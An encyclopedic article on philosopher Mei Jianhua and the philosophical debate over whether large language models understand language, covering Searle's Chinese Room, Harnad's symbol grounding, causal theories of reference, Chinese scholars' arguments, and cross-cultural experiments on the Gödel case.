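# Mei Jianhua on whether large language models understand language

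## Mei Jianhua and the question of machine understanding

Philosophers and linguists disagree over whether systems such as ChatGPT understand language or only produce it. Mei Jianhua (梅剑华, b. 1980) is a Chinese philosopher of mind who also speaks publicly on artificial intelligence. He earned his doctorate at Peking University and is now a professor at Shanxi University's School of Philosophy and chief editor of *Cognitive Science* (认知科学), a bilingual journal according to the biographical note in the Beijing News (新京报) interview *对话哲学学者梅剑华* (2026).

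The same note lists his fields as philosophy of mind, experimental philosophy and the comparison of Chinese and Western thought. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Jianhua Mei* adds the philosophy of AI, metaphysics and pre-Qin philosophy (Chinese thought before 221 BC), and mentions a 2022–2023 fellowship on the metaphysics of virtual reality. Experimental philosophy uses surveys and experiments to study the intuitions on which philosophical arguments rely. Mei told the Beijing News that it is close to cognitive science and even closer to cultural and social psychology. He says much of philosophy depends on intuitions that may differ with a person's sex, culture or occupation. This matters for machine understanding because one argument in the dispute, about what names refer to, starts from such an intuition.

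### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Its developers train it to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then looks up the token that did come next and computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it:

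error = −log p(next token | tokens so far)

The error is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms) if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.2, and about 0.2 if it gave a probability of 0.8. The program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large body of text. Nobody supplies definitions or rules of grammar. To write, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

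The network's processing is more sophisticated than the word "prediction" may suggest. The linguist Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2024), in *ChatGPT 等大模型的语言处理机制及其理论蕴涵*, explains that the model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, which reflects the words it tends to appear with in text. Attention and further layers of the network then track the grammatical and semantic relations among the words of a passage and pass that information forward. After the initial pre-training, ChatGPT also went through supervised fine-tuning and a stage of rewards and penalties, according to Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾), a philosopher at Fudan University. These later stages train the program to answer people rather than just continue a text.

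When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, philosophers had been arguing for decades about an imaginary machine whose written answers nobody could tell from a native speaker's. Now anyone with an internet connection could question a program that came close. Its fluency counted in favour of understanding, although the way it was trained seemed to count against it. In *从三种复杂句看ChatGPT是不是随机鹦鹉?*, Yuan (2025) reports that many people are convinced such models grasp meanings and concepts and can reason with common sense, while many others hold that the models have learned only the surface order of words and have no model of the world behind it. Most of the reasoning for the second view is much older than the technology.

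### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument comes from the American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say, because it had general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI claimed that a computer running such a program literally understood the story.

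Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch follows, with more rules for choosing which characters to hand back. He can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and the rules the program. In time he follows the rules so well that his answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. An outsider would find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Since the computer has nothing that he lacks in the Chinese case, Searle concludes that it does not understand the stories either.

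He argues in running prose, but the reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal: they consist of operations on symbols that the machine distinguishes by shape.
2. Minds have content: the belief that it is raining is about the weather, and this makes it the belief it is, whatever sentence expresses it.
3. Form does not suffice for content.
4. Therefore running a program is never sufficient, by itself, for having a mind or understanding a language.

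The Chinese room story is meant to support the premise that form does not suffice for content, and nearly all the controversy concerns that premise. Searle's conclusion is narrower than many readers assume. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines. He holds that understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, much as lactation depends on a particular biochemistry, and he leaves open whether another material could have the same powers. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to produce understanding.

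Searle's argument, if it works at all, works against language models too, though one could object that a neural network contains nothing like Schank's hand-written restaurant script. Searle considered a similar objection about a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man open and close valves according to a rulebook. The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. Likewise, a person could in principle do a language model's arithmetic by hand, given an absurd amount of time, without learning what any word means.

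The systems reply has held up best. It says that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, yet he still understands no Chinese. A defender may say that the man's head now houses two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that they are nothing alike, because in English the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Searle wrote this in 1980, but it is also a very good description of next-token prediction. He adds that the only ground for crediting the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that its answers are right, and whether right answers are enough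 is the point in dispute.

The memorising step is weaker than it looks because it requires that a person understand whatever any system inside him understands, which the defender of the systems reply denies. Searle has a stronger point when he asks what independent reason there is to believe in the hidden Chinese speaker. But the man's ignorance is not independent evidence against one either, since he can report only on himself. The remaining disagreement is about whether fluent behaviour, produced by a sufficiently rich internal organisation, is evidence that a system understands.

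Others gave the robot reply, which puts the computer inside a robot with a camera to see and limbs to act. Searle observes that they already concede something to him by adding causal contact with the world to symbol manipulation. He then imagines the room inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this. To him they are just more characters, so in his view the camera and limbs add no understanding.

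### Grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took the Chinese Room as one instance of the more general problem of how the symbols in a machine could have meaning for the machine itself, and not only for the people who use it. The words in a book, for example, mean something to its readers but not to the book.

Harnad's example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this book alone looks up one string of unknown characters and finds only more of them, never their meaning. Learning this way is very hard but perhaps possible, since cryptologists decipher ancient scripts by relying on a first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad then supposes that the learner has no first language and must start from the dictionary. He thinks this would be impossible, and he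 believes a purely symbolic mind would face the same task.

His solution is to connect some words to things without using other words. A person who sees two horses can compare them using sensory images. To call something a horse rather than a mule or a donkey, the person also needs a learned detector for the features that distinguish horses. The word "horse" then names whatever the detector picks out. Once enough words are connected to things this way, the person can learn others from descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z".

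Harnad's 1990 argument was about symbol systems, which by his definition did not include neural networks. He proposed neural networks as a likely mechanism for learning the features. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) nevertheless finds an analogous problem in models trained only on text. Such a model has processed the word "horse" in a great many sentences without ever having contact with a horse.

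Harnad himself has since applied the argument to ChatGPT. In *Language writ large* (2025), which is mostly a dialogue with the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, he denies that it understands and adds that nobody understands how it does so well without understanding. He distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and action, from indirect grounding, through verbal definition. A definition can ground a new word only for someone who already has grounding for the words in it. Only a small number of words need direct grounding, since his group found in its work on dictionaries that roughly a thousand words were enough to define all the rest. ChatGPT has no directly grounded words, so it lacks grounding completely. Like a dictionary, it can explain a new word to a human reader who already has grounding for the words in the explanation, but the explanation doesn't ground the word for ChatGPT itself.

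Harnad also disagrees with Searle about robots. Searle can take the place of a chatbot because a program is the same whoever carries it out, but this isn't true of seeing and moving. Harnad would say that a man who shuffles symbols inside a robot's head has taken over its computer but has not become the robot, so his failure to understand proves nothing about whether the robot understands. Harnad seems to have the better argument if the camera and limbs are part of the thing that is supposed to understand, but Searle treats them as attachments that send in more symbols.

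*Symbols and grounding in large language models* notes that philosophers of language and cognitive scientists disagree about whether meaning needs grounding at all. It also reports that researchers have often aligned the internal space of a text-trained model with one derived from perception, closely enough that the model could learn to caption images without any change to its own representations. Text alone therefore seems to preserve much of the structure of what people see. Harnad could accept this finding and reply that the words had no connection to the images until somebody built one. Models that take in pictures as well as text are harder to classify. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree and argues that current models combining text with other senses have a shallow form of it. This allows a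 middle position that Searle's "zero" rules out.

### Reference

Another argument concerns reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. On the descriptive theory, a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. On the causal theory, a name refers to the thing it was originally given to, because each speaker picked the name up from earlier speakers in a chain that goes back to the naming. A speaker can therefore use the name to refer to the thing even while holding false beliefs about it.

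Saul Kripke's standard example, from *Naming and Necessity*, concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Suppose a speaker has heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man named Schmidt actually found the proof, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. On the descriptive theory, the speaker's use of "Gödel" refers to Schmidt, because Schmidt is the man who fits the description. Kripke found this plainly wrong. He held that the speaker is talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him. On the causal theory, the name does refer to Gödel, because the causal chain behind it leads back to him.

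The case is less secure than its fame suggests. Ding and Liu (2022) point out in *Kripke's Gödel case* that it is ambiguous, because people attach different types of description to a name. A speaker might think of Gödel as the man who found the proof, but also as the man textbooks credit with it, and the second description fits Gödel even if he stole the proof. The case also relies on readers' intuitions about whom the speaker means, and Mallon, Machery and colleagues warn in *Against Arguments from Reference* that such intuitions vary across cultures and individuals.

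### Where the requirements come apart

People often combine such objections into the single complaint that language models do not understand, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* drops the word "understanding" before discussing them. The objections rest on different requirements. Searle requires a system to have the right causal powers, whatever program it runs. Harnad requires a system to be able to pick out the things its words are about. The causal theory requires only that a speaker belong to the right chain of speakers for a name to refer.

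A chatbot trained only on text fails both Searle's and Harnad's requirements. But its use of "Gödel" might still refer to Gödel on the causal theory, if training on people's sentences counts as joining the causal chain. It might do even better on the descriptive theory, since it can produce more true descriptions of Gödel than most people can. Harnad would object that these descriptions all consist of ungrounded words.

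A robot that could recognise horses and deal with them as competently as a person does would meet Harnad's demand for grounding, but it would not convince Searle that it understands, so long as a program accounts for everything it does. If the robot had grown up away from human speakers and made up its own words, its word for "horse" would be grounded, but it would have no name for Gödel. The man in the Chinese Room, by contrast, has a human brain with every causal power Searle could require, yet he cannot connect any Chinese character to the thing it stands for.

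## What Mei has written and said about AI

A search found no paper by Mei on large language models. The available sources are a long interview from August 2026, a seminar announcement and a few short biographical notes. He does not state in any of them whether a system such as ChatGPT understands language, though readers could easily mistake some of his remarks in the interview for an answer.

### Talks and research interests

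Mei gave a seminar in Beijing on 28 March 2025. Renmin University of China's announcement, *Rethinking the Relationship between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2025), has the subtitle "From the Turing Test to Deepseek". In the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops language models. The seminar's subject was therefore close to the question that divides Searle and his critics, whether giving the right answers is enough for understanding. But the announcement has no abstract, and the title could suit either a defence of Turing's test or an attack on it.

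On 26 and 27 April, Mei took part in Peking University's *Workshop on Philosophy and AI* (2025). One session was about a book subtitled *A Philosophical Defense of AI Cognition*, by Herman Cappelen, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Mei was not among the speakers, and his attendance is no evidence that he agrees with Cappelen.

His biography in the workshop manual is more informative. It mentions a "Self-based physicalist worldview" and a pluralistic approach to explaining consciousness. Neither shows whether Mei thinks a computer could understand language. Physicalism is the view that everything that exists, including the brain, is physical. A physicalist can still hold that understanding depends on what a system is made of, how it is organised, or its contact with the world. Pluralism here concerns how to explain consciousness, and whether understanding requires consciousness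 is a separate question.

The Berggruen Institute says Mei planned to draw on both Eastern and Western metaphysics for his earlier project on virtual reality. It lists his main concerns as consciousness, causality, the self and reality in the light of contemporary science, but does not mention language. His fellowship there overlapped with the release of ChatGPT, and the seminar, the workshop and the interview all came later. Without an earlier statement from him on machine understanding, there is no way to tell whether ChatGPT changed his mind.

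### The August 2026 interview

The Beijing News (新京报) interviewed Mei after he presented his latest philosophical thinking on AI at the Fangtang Forum (方塘论坛), run by a research institute at Tsinghua University. The published interview does not include what he told the forum. The interviewers took their theme from an interview he had given the year before, in which he said that people fundamentally need to know themselves. Most of the conversation is about how to live, and AI comes up only occasionally.

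The exchange closest to the debate about understanding is about embodiment, meaning having a body that senses and acts. An interviewer remarked that children now grow up in digital surroundings and have less and less embodied experience. Mei replied that, in theory, AI can simulate anything imaginable. In practice, he thought this would help people who already have rich life experience but might limit those who don't. He said an autistic child, for example, might gain some initial confidence through a virtual world, while other children need protection from a virtual world that narrows their lives. Mei added that he too finds it hard to stop watching short videos, and he suggested rules such as keeping the phone out of the bedroom.

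Mei's remark about simulation answered a question about what children lose, and it was about the people who use the technology, though a reader could take it to mean that a machine needs no body to understand. Searle could accept the remark, since he denied only that a simulation of understanding would understand anything. Someone who believes that language models understand could also accept it.

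Just before this exchange, Mei had distinguished things that happen to a person (经历) from those that become experience (经验) and part of who the person is. He grew up in the mountains of Hubei, where he had no electricity until he was eight and the walk to town took five or six hours. He suspects that people there form stronger emotional ties because visiting one another takes such effort. He doubts that children today experience more of the world, despite advances in technology, and he recommends getting to know one's neighbours.

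Mei clearly thinks that lived experience matters a great deal in a human life. This is different from Harnad's view that words have no meaning for a system that cannot pick out the things they name. A person can worry about a child who spends all day in front of a screen and still have no opinion on whether the word "horse" means anything to a chatbot.

Mei's most concrete example of a language model in use came from his own family. His second brother, who had late-stage lung cancer, used AI to look for new treatments and learn how to claim back his medical costs. Whenever his doctors in Yichang proposed a treatment plan, he talked it over with Doubao (豆包), a Chinese chatbot. Mei said that his brother became something of an expert this way and also came to know himself better through AI. His brother died a week after the interview.

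Mei highly praises what a chatbot can do for someone, but the expertise he describes is his brother's. Even Harnad accepts that ChatGPT can explain new words to people. So the brother's story is consistent both with the view that large language models understand language and with the view that they don't.

Mei was less enthusiastic about how so much information affects young people. He said that without the internet and AI, people would know far less about the world and imagine more. Young people now use what they know to plan their futures in detail, and he thinks that having too many apparent choices and wanting to control what comes next make them less able to act.

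### Labels and intuitions

In the interview, Mei rejected the kind of label from which one might infer his view of language models. He said that he is not an "-ist" of any philosophical school, not even an "experimentalist" in his own field, and that such labels do harm. He would rather look at whether actual people respect others, can accept being contradicted and manage their own lives well, because expressing an idea and living by it are often two different things. Mei was talking about people, though one could make the same criticism of chatbots, which express ideas without living by them.

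Mei's remarks on experimental philosophy bear more on how to argue about machines. He holds that every philosophical idea depends on the cognition of the person who proposes it. For example, someone may have the intuition that killing is wrong, conclude that killing anyone is wrong, and build an ethics on that. He thinks science is different because experiments can test a claim regardless of what the scientist thinks. He also asked why Chinese philosophy has been more concerned with self-cultivation and Greek philosophy with truth, reasoning and refutation, and he connects such differences with the way people think.

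This approach could apply to the Chinese Room, though Mei did not make the connection in the interview. Searle relies on his readers to find it absurd that the man and his rulebook together understand Chinese. An experimental philosopher could survey how many people share that reaction and whether it varies with their language or training. The results would show how secure Searle's starting point is, but not whether the room, or a language model, understands anything.

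The interview is good evidence of Mei's attitude to labels, lived experience and the everyday use of AI, but in the published text neither interviewer asked him whether a chatbot understands what it writes. A paper by Mei on language models would be much better evidence of his position, because he would have to explain what he means by understanding and answer objections. A transcript of the Renmin or Fangtang talk could show which arguments he found convincing at the time, even if he left some unfinished.

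## Philosophical arguments in the Chinese debate

Several Chinese philosophers and linguists have published the kind of argument that Mei's interview lacks. They disagree about whether text can give a machine enough experience, or enough knowledge of the world, to understand words. Some think the question itself needs changing.

### Tokens and experience

Xu Yingjin (2025), in *Reflections on the Empiricist Assumption of Large Language Models*, bases his case against the models on the work of the Japanese philosopher Miki Kiyoshi (1897–1945). Miki thought the British empiricists, who held that knowledge comes from experience, had too thin a notion of experience. David Hume held that experience begins with separate impressions, such as a single note, and that the mind forms ideas and habits as the same impressions recur together. Miki objected that people hear a whole melody, not one note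 after another. He also held that experience involves something a person has really encountered, as when people speak of "life experience".

Xu thinks language models repeat Hume's mistake, with tokens in place of impressions. He compares their vectors to positions in a typesetter's tray where related pieces of type lie close together.

In Hume's theory, repetition strengthens the link between two impressions but leaves the impressions unchanged. Miki replied that perception changes with practice. Xu notes, for example, that a Chinese reader's eyes move over a Chinese text differently from those of a foreigner who can't read it. Usage can also change too quickly for statistics to reflect. Under the naming taboos of ancient China, for example, people had to avoid certain characters because someone powerful required it. Xu argues that training treats all text alike, so a model cannot give a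 single authoritative source its proper weight. He thinks the same statistical averaging partly explains why models often state falsehoods, and that it also leaves them unable to reason properly about what would happen if the facts were different.

The analogy is flawed because only a model's input consists of unchanging units. A token starts with the same vector every time, but attention then adapts that vector to the sentence, as Yuan's 2024 paper explains. Xu's point about reasoning is also open to dispute. Another article in the same journal issue as his paper argues, according to the editor's introduction, that language models can imitate causal and counterfactual reasoning without an explicit causal model. Wu Chengcheng (吴程程), in *Will Philosophers Be Replaced*, even finds support in Edmund Husserl's philosophy for training on huge amounts of data. Xu makes a stronger point when he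 says that a model trained only on text has no sense impressions, which is close to Harnad's complaint.

### Xu's disagreement with Searle

Searle held that a program would understand nothing even if its answers were perfect. Xu says that a follower of Miki need not make so strong a claim. He thinks that no machine yet gives the perfect answers the Chinese Room assumes, and that current language models clearly fall short of them. In his view, general AI may be possible in the future, provided its builders know whom it is meant to serve and start from a theory of the mind with a richer notion of experience.

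Mei thinks the developers of language models have no such theory. As evidence, he cites two estimates of what improves a model. A team at OpenAI found that the number of parameters mattered about three times as much as the amount of data, while a team at DeepMind found that they mattered about equally. This is a fair criticism of the science, but it doesn't show that the models fail to understand, since people understood language long before anyone had a theory of how they did it.

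Xu's claim about performance is out of date. He relied on papers from 2022 and 2024 about the limits of models' mathematical and logical reasoning. But Yuan reports that OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, scored 83 per cent on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4o. In July 2025, a month before Xu's paper appeared, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the Olympiad itself. Xu also mentions the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, who has no schooling but manages some geometry after Socrates questions him for a few minutes. The boy still needs far less training than any model, but that is a difference in how they learn, and the Chinese Room sets a standard only for the answers.

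Xu also sets that standard higher than Searle, who asked for answers about short stories that match a native speaker's, whereas Xu asks for language processing that satisfies its users completely. The models of late 2026 very probably meet Searle's standard. A narrower version of Xu's claim may survive, since the Peking University linguist Zhan Weidong (詹卫东, 2026), in *从范式嬗变看语言学与人工智能的融合路径*, finds that models are still worse than native speakers at uncovering deep regularities not fully expressed in the surface pattern of words. In a 2023 paper on chatbots and self-deception, Xu reported that ChatGPT could not portray the inner conflicts of literary characters, but that test is now too old to be much evidence about current models.

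Xu was much more hopeful about computers in his 2012 paper *如何让电脑真正懂汉语?* ("How can we make computers really understand Chinese?"). There he argued that Searle relies on two assumptions: that syntax, the rules for handling symbols, is separate from semantics, their meaning; and that meaning is a relation between a symbol and an object outside the system. Xu rejected both. He proposed that a term gets its meaning from its place in a network of other terms, and he used a reasoning system by the computer scientist Pei Wang (王培) to make this precise. If V is the system's vocabulary and the arrow means roughly "belongs to", a term T has an intension and an extension:

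intension of T = {x in V such that T → x}

extension of T = {x in V such that x → T}

In Xu's example, the intension of "bird" contains "animal" and "fly", and its extension contains "raven" and "eagle". The word's meaning changes as the system learns new terms. Chinese characters suited this approach because many have meaningful parts. For example, in the traditional analysis, 武 ("martial") combines 止 ("stop") with 戈 (a weapon).

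Harnad would object that such a network, like his dictionary, leads only from one symbol to another. Xu could partly answer this because he allowed images as terms, so stored pictures of birds could belong to the extension of 鸟 ("bird"). Xu's 2012 and 2025 papers are harder to reconcile. In 2012 he thought that Searle's objection seemed not to apply to neural networks, whose internal states could have meaning through their positions in a conceptual space. In 2025 he criticized empiricism for failing to account for reference to external objects. Xu could reply that Wang's system keeps revising its network from its own experience, but anyone who accepts the 2012 account has some reason to think that a language model's vectors have meaning too.

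### Plato's cave

Yuan Yulin defends language models in a 2025 paper, *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么?* ("What exactly did ChatGPT and other large language models get right?"). He thinks a language model is more like the cave in Plato's *Republic* than the Chinese Room. Plato's prisoners face a wall and see only the shadows of objects that pass in front of a fire behind them. Yuan compares sentences to these shadows. Because the people who wrote the sentences had dealt with real things, he thinks a language model can piece together from them an approximate, and sometimes distorted, model of the world.

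Mei's main example is the word "table" (桌子). He looked at the first 500 sentences containing it in a Peking University corpus and picked out 33. From these alone, a reader can learn that tables are made of wood, stone or iron, that they have legs, tops and sometimes drawers, and that they may be round, square or long. People eat, write and play mahjong at them, and hide under them when robbers come. Someone who hits his head on a table gets a lump, and a vase may fall off and break if someone knocks the table. Understanding some of the sentences also requires this knowledge. The Chinese for "sit on a table" often means to sit at one, but in a sentence about a man who breaks a theatre's rules by not using the benches, it means he sits on the table itself.

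The example shows how much information text contains, but Yuan chose and interpreted the sentences already knowing what a table was. Harnad's learner, who has no first language, would find only more unknown words. To explain how a model could do better, Yuan cites the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. Both argue that a network trained to predict the next word must represent whatever produced the text, because word counts alone would not predict well enough. Yuan also reports a study by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of everyday actions, such as boiling water, with only about 60 per cent accuracy. This is stronger evidence against an accurate world model than against a rough one, and GPT-4 is now an old system.

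Yuan's argument against the Chinese Room itself is weaker. He says that a translation manual could not answer questions that require knowledge of the world. But Searle's man had more than a translation manual. One of the batches of Chinese writing he was given was a script, which in Schank's program held general information about restaurants. Searle could accept that a language model contains a lot of information about tables and still deny that it understands the word "table".

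"Hungry" (饿) is a harder case because it names a feeling. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, whom Yuan cites, argue that a person who says "I'm hungry" is reporting a bodily state, while a model just produces a likely string of words. Given another prompt, it would produce "I am not hungry" in the same way. Yuan largely agrees that the models feel nothing, but he argues that they can still learn from text that hunger comes from an empty stomach and goes away with food, that a person can forget it until he smells dinner, and that it can cause trembling and even death. He compares such a model to a person blind from birth who learns from others that grass is green and the setting sun is red.

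The comparison only partly supports Yuan. A blind person has touched grass and felt the warmth of the sun, so most of the other words in the explanation are already grounded, whereas a text-only model has no grounded words to start from. Xu had argued in a 2023 paper on imagination that ChatGPT, without a body, cannot grasp the real meaning of words for bodily feelings, and *Unsurpassable Understanding* likewise objects that generative AI cannot call up embodied experience. In the paper on his sentence tests, Yuan himself credits the models with linguistic meaning but not necessarily with embodied meaning. He and his critics therefore agree on much of what a model can do with "hungry", and disagree mainly about whether that counts as understanding.

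### Changing the question

Zhou Boqiao (周柏乔, 2024), in *Does ChatGPT Use Our Language?*, begins with a puzzle. If ChatGPT has no thoughts to express, it seems unable to speak, yet people can come to know their own thoughts better by talking to it, as they can with another speaker. Zhou draws on the American philosophers W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour, and Donald Davidson, who described an interpreter working out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together. He concludes that ChatGPT can count as a language user if it can keep up a dialogue with a human who makes sense of its words by translating or interpreting them.

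Mei qualifies this view by drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that language belongs to a form of life. He says ChatGPT does not share the human form of life, so nobody should take its statements about itself seriously. He also expects it to do badly at interpreting something new when it has little established knowledge to rely on. The difficulty with Zhou's main condition is that it depends so much on human interpretation. People can read sense into almost anything, although a long conversation is much harder to explain this way than a single sentence.

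In *大模型的理解力之争与理解观新叙事*, Xiao Feng (肖峰, 2024), of Shanghai University, finds that those who deny that the models understand appeal to embodiment and to how the models work, while those who affirm it appeal to what the models can do and to subjective experience. He wants a broader concept of understanding that combines the human-centred and functional views and allows for people and machines to complement each other. In *Understand Machine's Understanding*, Shen, Wang and Luo argue that a machine translation system can learn from bilingual texts how two languages combine their parts, and so understand language in its own way. A broader concept may describe such systems better, but it cannot by itself answer Searle, who would say that they have acquired a different ability and that we are only calling it understanding.

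Chen Baoya (陈保亚) and Chen Yue (陈樾) keep the ordinary concept of understanding and ask how a machine might satisfy it. Their 2024 paper in Peking University's journal, *人类语言习得的亲知还原模式*, distinguishes learning from words (言知) from learning by acquaintance, or experience (亲知). They argue that ChatGPT has enough memory and computing power to work out the units and rules of a language from words alone, whereas the human brain has much less of both, so people must rely on acquaintance. They suggest that later models might also learn by acquaintance, and that one could then perhaps say robots truly understand language.

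Harnad would welcome this proposal, but Searle would not, because he thought a camera only brings more symbols into the room. The argument also doesn't show that understanding requires experience. If people learn by acquaintance because their brains cannot store enough text, that explains only why humans need experience.

### What a model's names refer to

The causal theory of reference requires less of a speaker than most of these authors do. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch imagines Martha, who has lived cut off from the news and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist tells her only that Obama was not born in the United States, which is false. Yet she refers to Obama when she asks whether he is still alive.

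Kripke added a condition: anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. This looks like a serious obstacle for Koch, because he assumes that language models have no mental states and therefore no intentions. His answer goes as follows:

1. Kripke's condition is there to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones.
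2. People meet it by forming an intention when they learn the name. After that they need only avoid forming a contrary intention.
3. Training makes a model use words as its training texts use them, which keeps its uses in line without any intention.
4. So the names in a model's output refer to whatever they refer to in those texts.

Koch's conclusion is about semantic reference, which is what a name stands for in the language. He does not try to prove that the model itself refers to anyone.

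Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words exactly as people do in the training texts. A person may call a beach ball red because she can see it, or use words to apologise, and Koch doesn't claim that a model can do either. This is a fair objection to Koch's wording, but his argument requires only that names keep the same reference, which they could do even if a model used them very differently in other respects.

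Green reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He borrows the British philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language with a grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili but can tell the noun from the verb in "Mbwa anabweka" can perform a phatic act by saying it, and the sentence still means that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words. Language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green thinks that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep their usual meanings. The argument covers words such as "and" and "all" as well as names.

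Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject both conclusions in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. If a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. She need not put this intention into words, as long as one of her two concepts of "bat" explains why she spoke. A model, they say, encodes the word in the same vector either way, so nothing in the model could settle which is meant. They compare its output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. Readers supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz" meaning and can still learn from it.

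Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about the vector has the same problem as Xu's claim about tokens, because attention changes the vector according to context. Yuan gives an example of what this makes possible. He asked ChatGPT to explain the joke that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything, and it correctly separated "make up" in the sense of "compose" from "make up" in the sense of "invent". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the explanation is only more output for readers to interpret. But by their account an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, so they need a better reason to deny that a model has one.

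They raise a harder problem with names that many people share. If a famous boxer is the main source of the name "Muhammad" in the training texts, a causal theory may imply that a chatbot refers to the boxer when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. Green would treat the name as ambiguous and let the context decide. Koch has a more direct reply. He allows a chatbot to pick up a name from a user's message, in which case the reference would come from that user. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, questions the need for intentions more generally. He argues that words can get their meaning from an existing linguistic system even if the model has no mental states that are about anything. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's causal chains but allows a model's output to have meaning and to be true or false.

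The case for reference therefore seems stronger than the case against it, but it does not show that models understand language. Martha can refer to Obama while knowing almost nothing about him, and the names in a model's output could likewise refer even if the model understood nothing.

Among Chinese authors, Xu comes closest to the causal theory. His 2012 paper compares Kripke's account of names with that of Xu Shen (许慎), the Han dynasty scholar who compiled the dictionary *Shuowen Jiezi*. On his reading, the inventor of a character fixed its original meaning much as the first person to name a baby fixes what the name refers to, although later users may extend the meaning. He applied this to the history of Chinese writing, not to machine output. The argument from intentions has a parallel in *人工智能要考虑到溯因推理* (2023), by Randy LaPolla (罗仁地), an American linguist working in China. LaPolla holds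 that creating meaning depends on the hearer's guess at what the communicator intended, and that ChatGPT does not understand what it writes. Both papers predate Koch's.

None of this shows which side Mei takes. None of the twelve works that Xu cites in 2025 is by Mei. Guo Guichun (郭贵春) and Liang Dezhu (梁德柱), who have written about how language models change theories of cognition, are at Mei's university, but that does not show that he shares their views. His closest recorded contact with the argument about reference is the Peking University workshop that discussed Cappelen's book. Cappelen is one of the defenders of a causal account whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye criticise.

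## Experiments on speakers and on language models

### The Gödel case in two cultures

Philosophers in Mei's field, experimental philosophy, have tested whether people share the intuition behind the causal theory of reference. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues gave versions of Kripke's Gödel case to undergraduates at Rutgers University in the United States and at the University of Hong Kong. Earlier work in cultural psychology had found that Westerners rely more on causes when they classify things, and East Asians more on similarity. The researchers therefore expected the Americans to side with the causal theory more often than the Hong Kong students.

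After exclusions, 31 Western and 41 Chinese participants remained, who all read the stories in English. One story followed Kripke's closely, with a speaker called John. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really made the discovery or the person who claimed credit for it. A second story used a Chinese name, Tsu Ch'ung Chih, for a man who stole another astronomer's discovery of the exact times of the solstices.

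Each answer that agreed with the causal theory earned one point, so scores ran from 0 to 2. The Western students averaged 1.13, giving the causal answer about 57 per cent of the time, and the Chinese students averaged 0.63, or about 32 per cent. The difference was statistically significant. Even the Western students were close to evenly split on a question whose answer Kripke thought was obvious. Machery and colleagues suspect that the same person might answer differently on different occasions.

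They also used two stories modelled on Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah. Perhaps nobody did what the Bible says Jonah did, although the legend grew up around a real man. In that case, the descriptive theory implies that the name "Jonah" refers to nobody. The groups hardly differed on these stories (1.23 for the Western students, 1.32 for the Chinese), and both leaned towards the causal theory.

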